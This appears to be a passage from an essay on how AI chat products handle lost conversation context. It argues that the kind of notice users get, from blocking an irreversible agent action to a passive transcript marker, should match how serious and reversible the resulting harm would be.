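This is a good reason to be strict about what counts as telling users, but not a reason to prefer silence. Even without disclosure, OpenAI's terms already put the risk on users rather than the company, and they don't identify which messages the model is missing. Users accept those terms before the loss and can't act on them when it happens. By contrast, the message on the delete button appears in time for the user to make a choice.

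The objection also suggests that companies should put preserving instructions before disclosing their loss. If a company can easily preserve an instruction, telling users that it's gone shouldn't excuse the company for losing it. It should use notices for instructions it can't preserve, or for checking that it has preserved the right ones.

### Matching the notice to the loss

Interrupting the user is justified when the harm would be serious and hard to undo, and the user can prevent it immediately. If the harm is minor or easy to reverse, the user can deal with it when it appears, so a passive marker in the transcript is enough. Documentation suits limits that the assistant has no particular moment to announce. If the harm is serious but the user can't reasonably prevent it, none of these is adequate and the company has to fix the problem.

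| Loss | Possible harm | Can the user repair it in time? | What the product should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule about deleting, before an agent deletes files | Serious, often permanent | Yes, by refusing | Block the action and ask |
| A medicine the user takes, before advice on painkillers | Serious, possibly permanent | Yes, by repeating it | Have the assistant ask before it answers |
| A preference for British spelling | Minor, easy to undo | Yes | Mark the lost messages in the transcript |
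| An old joke or a replaced draft | Almost none | No need | Use the same marker, with no alert |
| Gradually poorer use of text still in view | Varies | Partly, with a new chat | Publish accuracy at different lengths |
| Weaker safeguards in an emotional conversation | Serious, possibly permanent | No | Repair the safeguards and publish the test results |

The interruptions in the first two rows come when the harm is close, which may be long after the loss, so they are much rarer. If the user of the illustrative chat asks for one deletion in the first 60 questions, they see one interruption instead of 20. The application also only has to detect that messages are missing and that the next step is hard to undo, without rating how important each dropped message was.

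Such a step is fairly easy to recognise when the agent has to call a tool to delete, send, pay or publish. It is harder to recognise with advice, because a recipe that is harmless to most people can be dangerous to someone with a nut allergy. A product could keep a short list of subjects, such as food, medicines and legal deadlines, and have the assistant check the relevant facts the first time each subject comes up after a loss. Any such list will miss something, so the passive marker should cover all the lost text, including the parts that seem trivial.
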